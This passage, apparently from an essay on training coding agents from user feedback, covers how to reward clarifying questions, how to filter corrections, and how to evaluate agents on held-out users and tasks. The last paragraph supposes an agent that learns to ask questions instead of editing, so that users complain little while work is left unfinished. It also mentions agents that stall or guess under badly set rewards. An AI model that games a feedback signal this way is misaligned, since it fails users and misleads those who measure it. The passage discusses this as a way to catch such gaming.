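Deciding how to reward an agent's questions takes more care than anything in the robot experiments. ThriftyDAgger limits how often a robot can ask for help, but a coding agent's question may be the best action available. If the reward penalises every question, the agent learns to guess, and if it penalises none, the agent learns to stall. Engineers can measure both errors with Zavattari's twin requests, which differ only in whether the agent has enough information. They can count needless questions when it does and wrong guesses when it doesn't. The two errors should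 also carry different penalties. Zavattari's burden formula gives a needless question the same weight as acting on an unclear request, although acting on an unclear request could mean sending the wrong document.

The reward should also leave out corrections that don't respond to a mistake by the agent, such as those made because the requirements changed. A person or another model has to identify these corrections before training.

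An agent should be evaluated with different people and tasks from those used to train it. The DAgger studies nearly meet this standard for tasks, since they trained on one collection of software problems and tested on another. For people, *Wink*'s comparison is strong because it assigned traffic to the two groups and counted something the program wasn't trained to reduce. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar standard: the company releases its code-completion model only if improvements hold up in developers' real work.

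Cursor's published measures are harder to interpret because they track whether edits stay in the code and whether users express dissatisfaction, which are close to the responses it trains on. The company also runs each version through a fixed set of tests before release, which guards against a general decline. A stronger check would be to exclude some users' responses from training and have reviewers read a sample of those users' sessions, including sessions without complaints. If an agent had learned to ask questions instead of making edits, those users would still complain little, but the reviewers would see the unfinished work.
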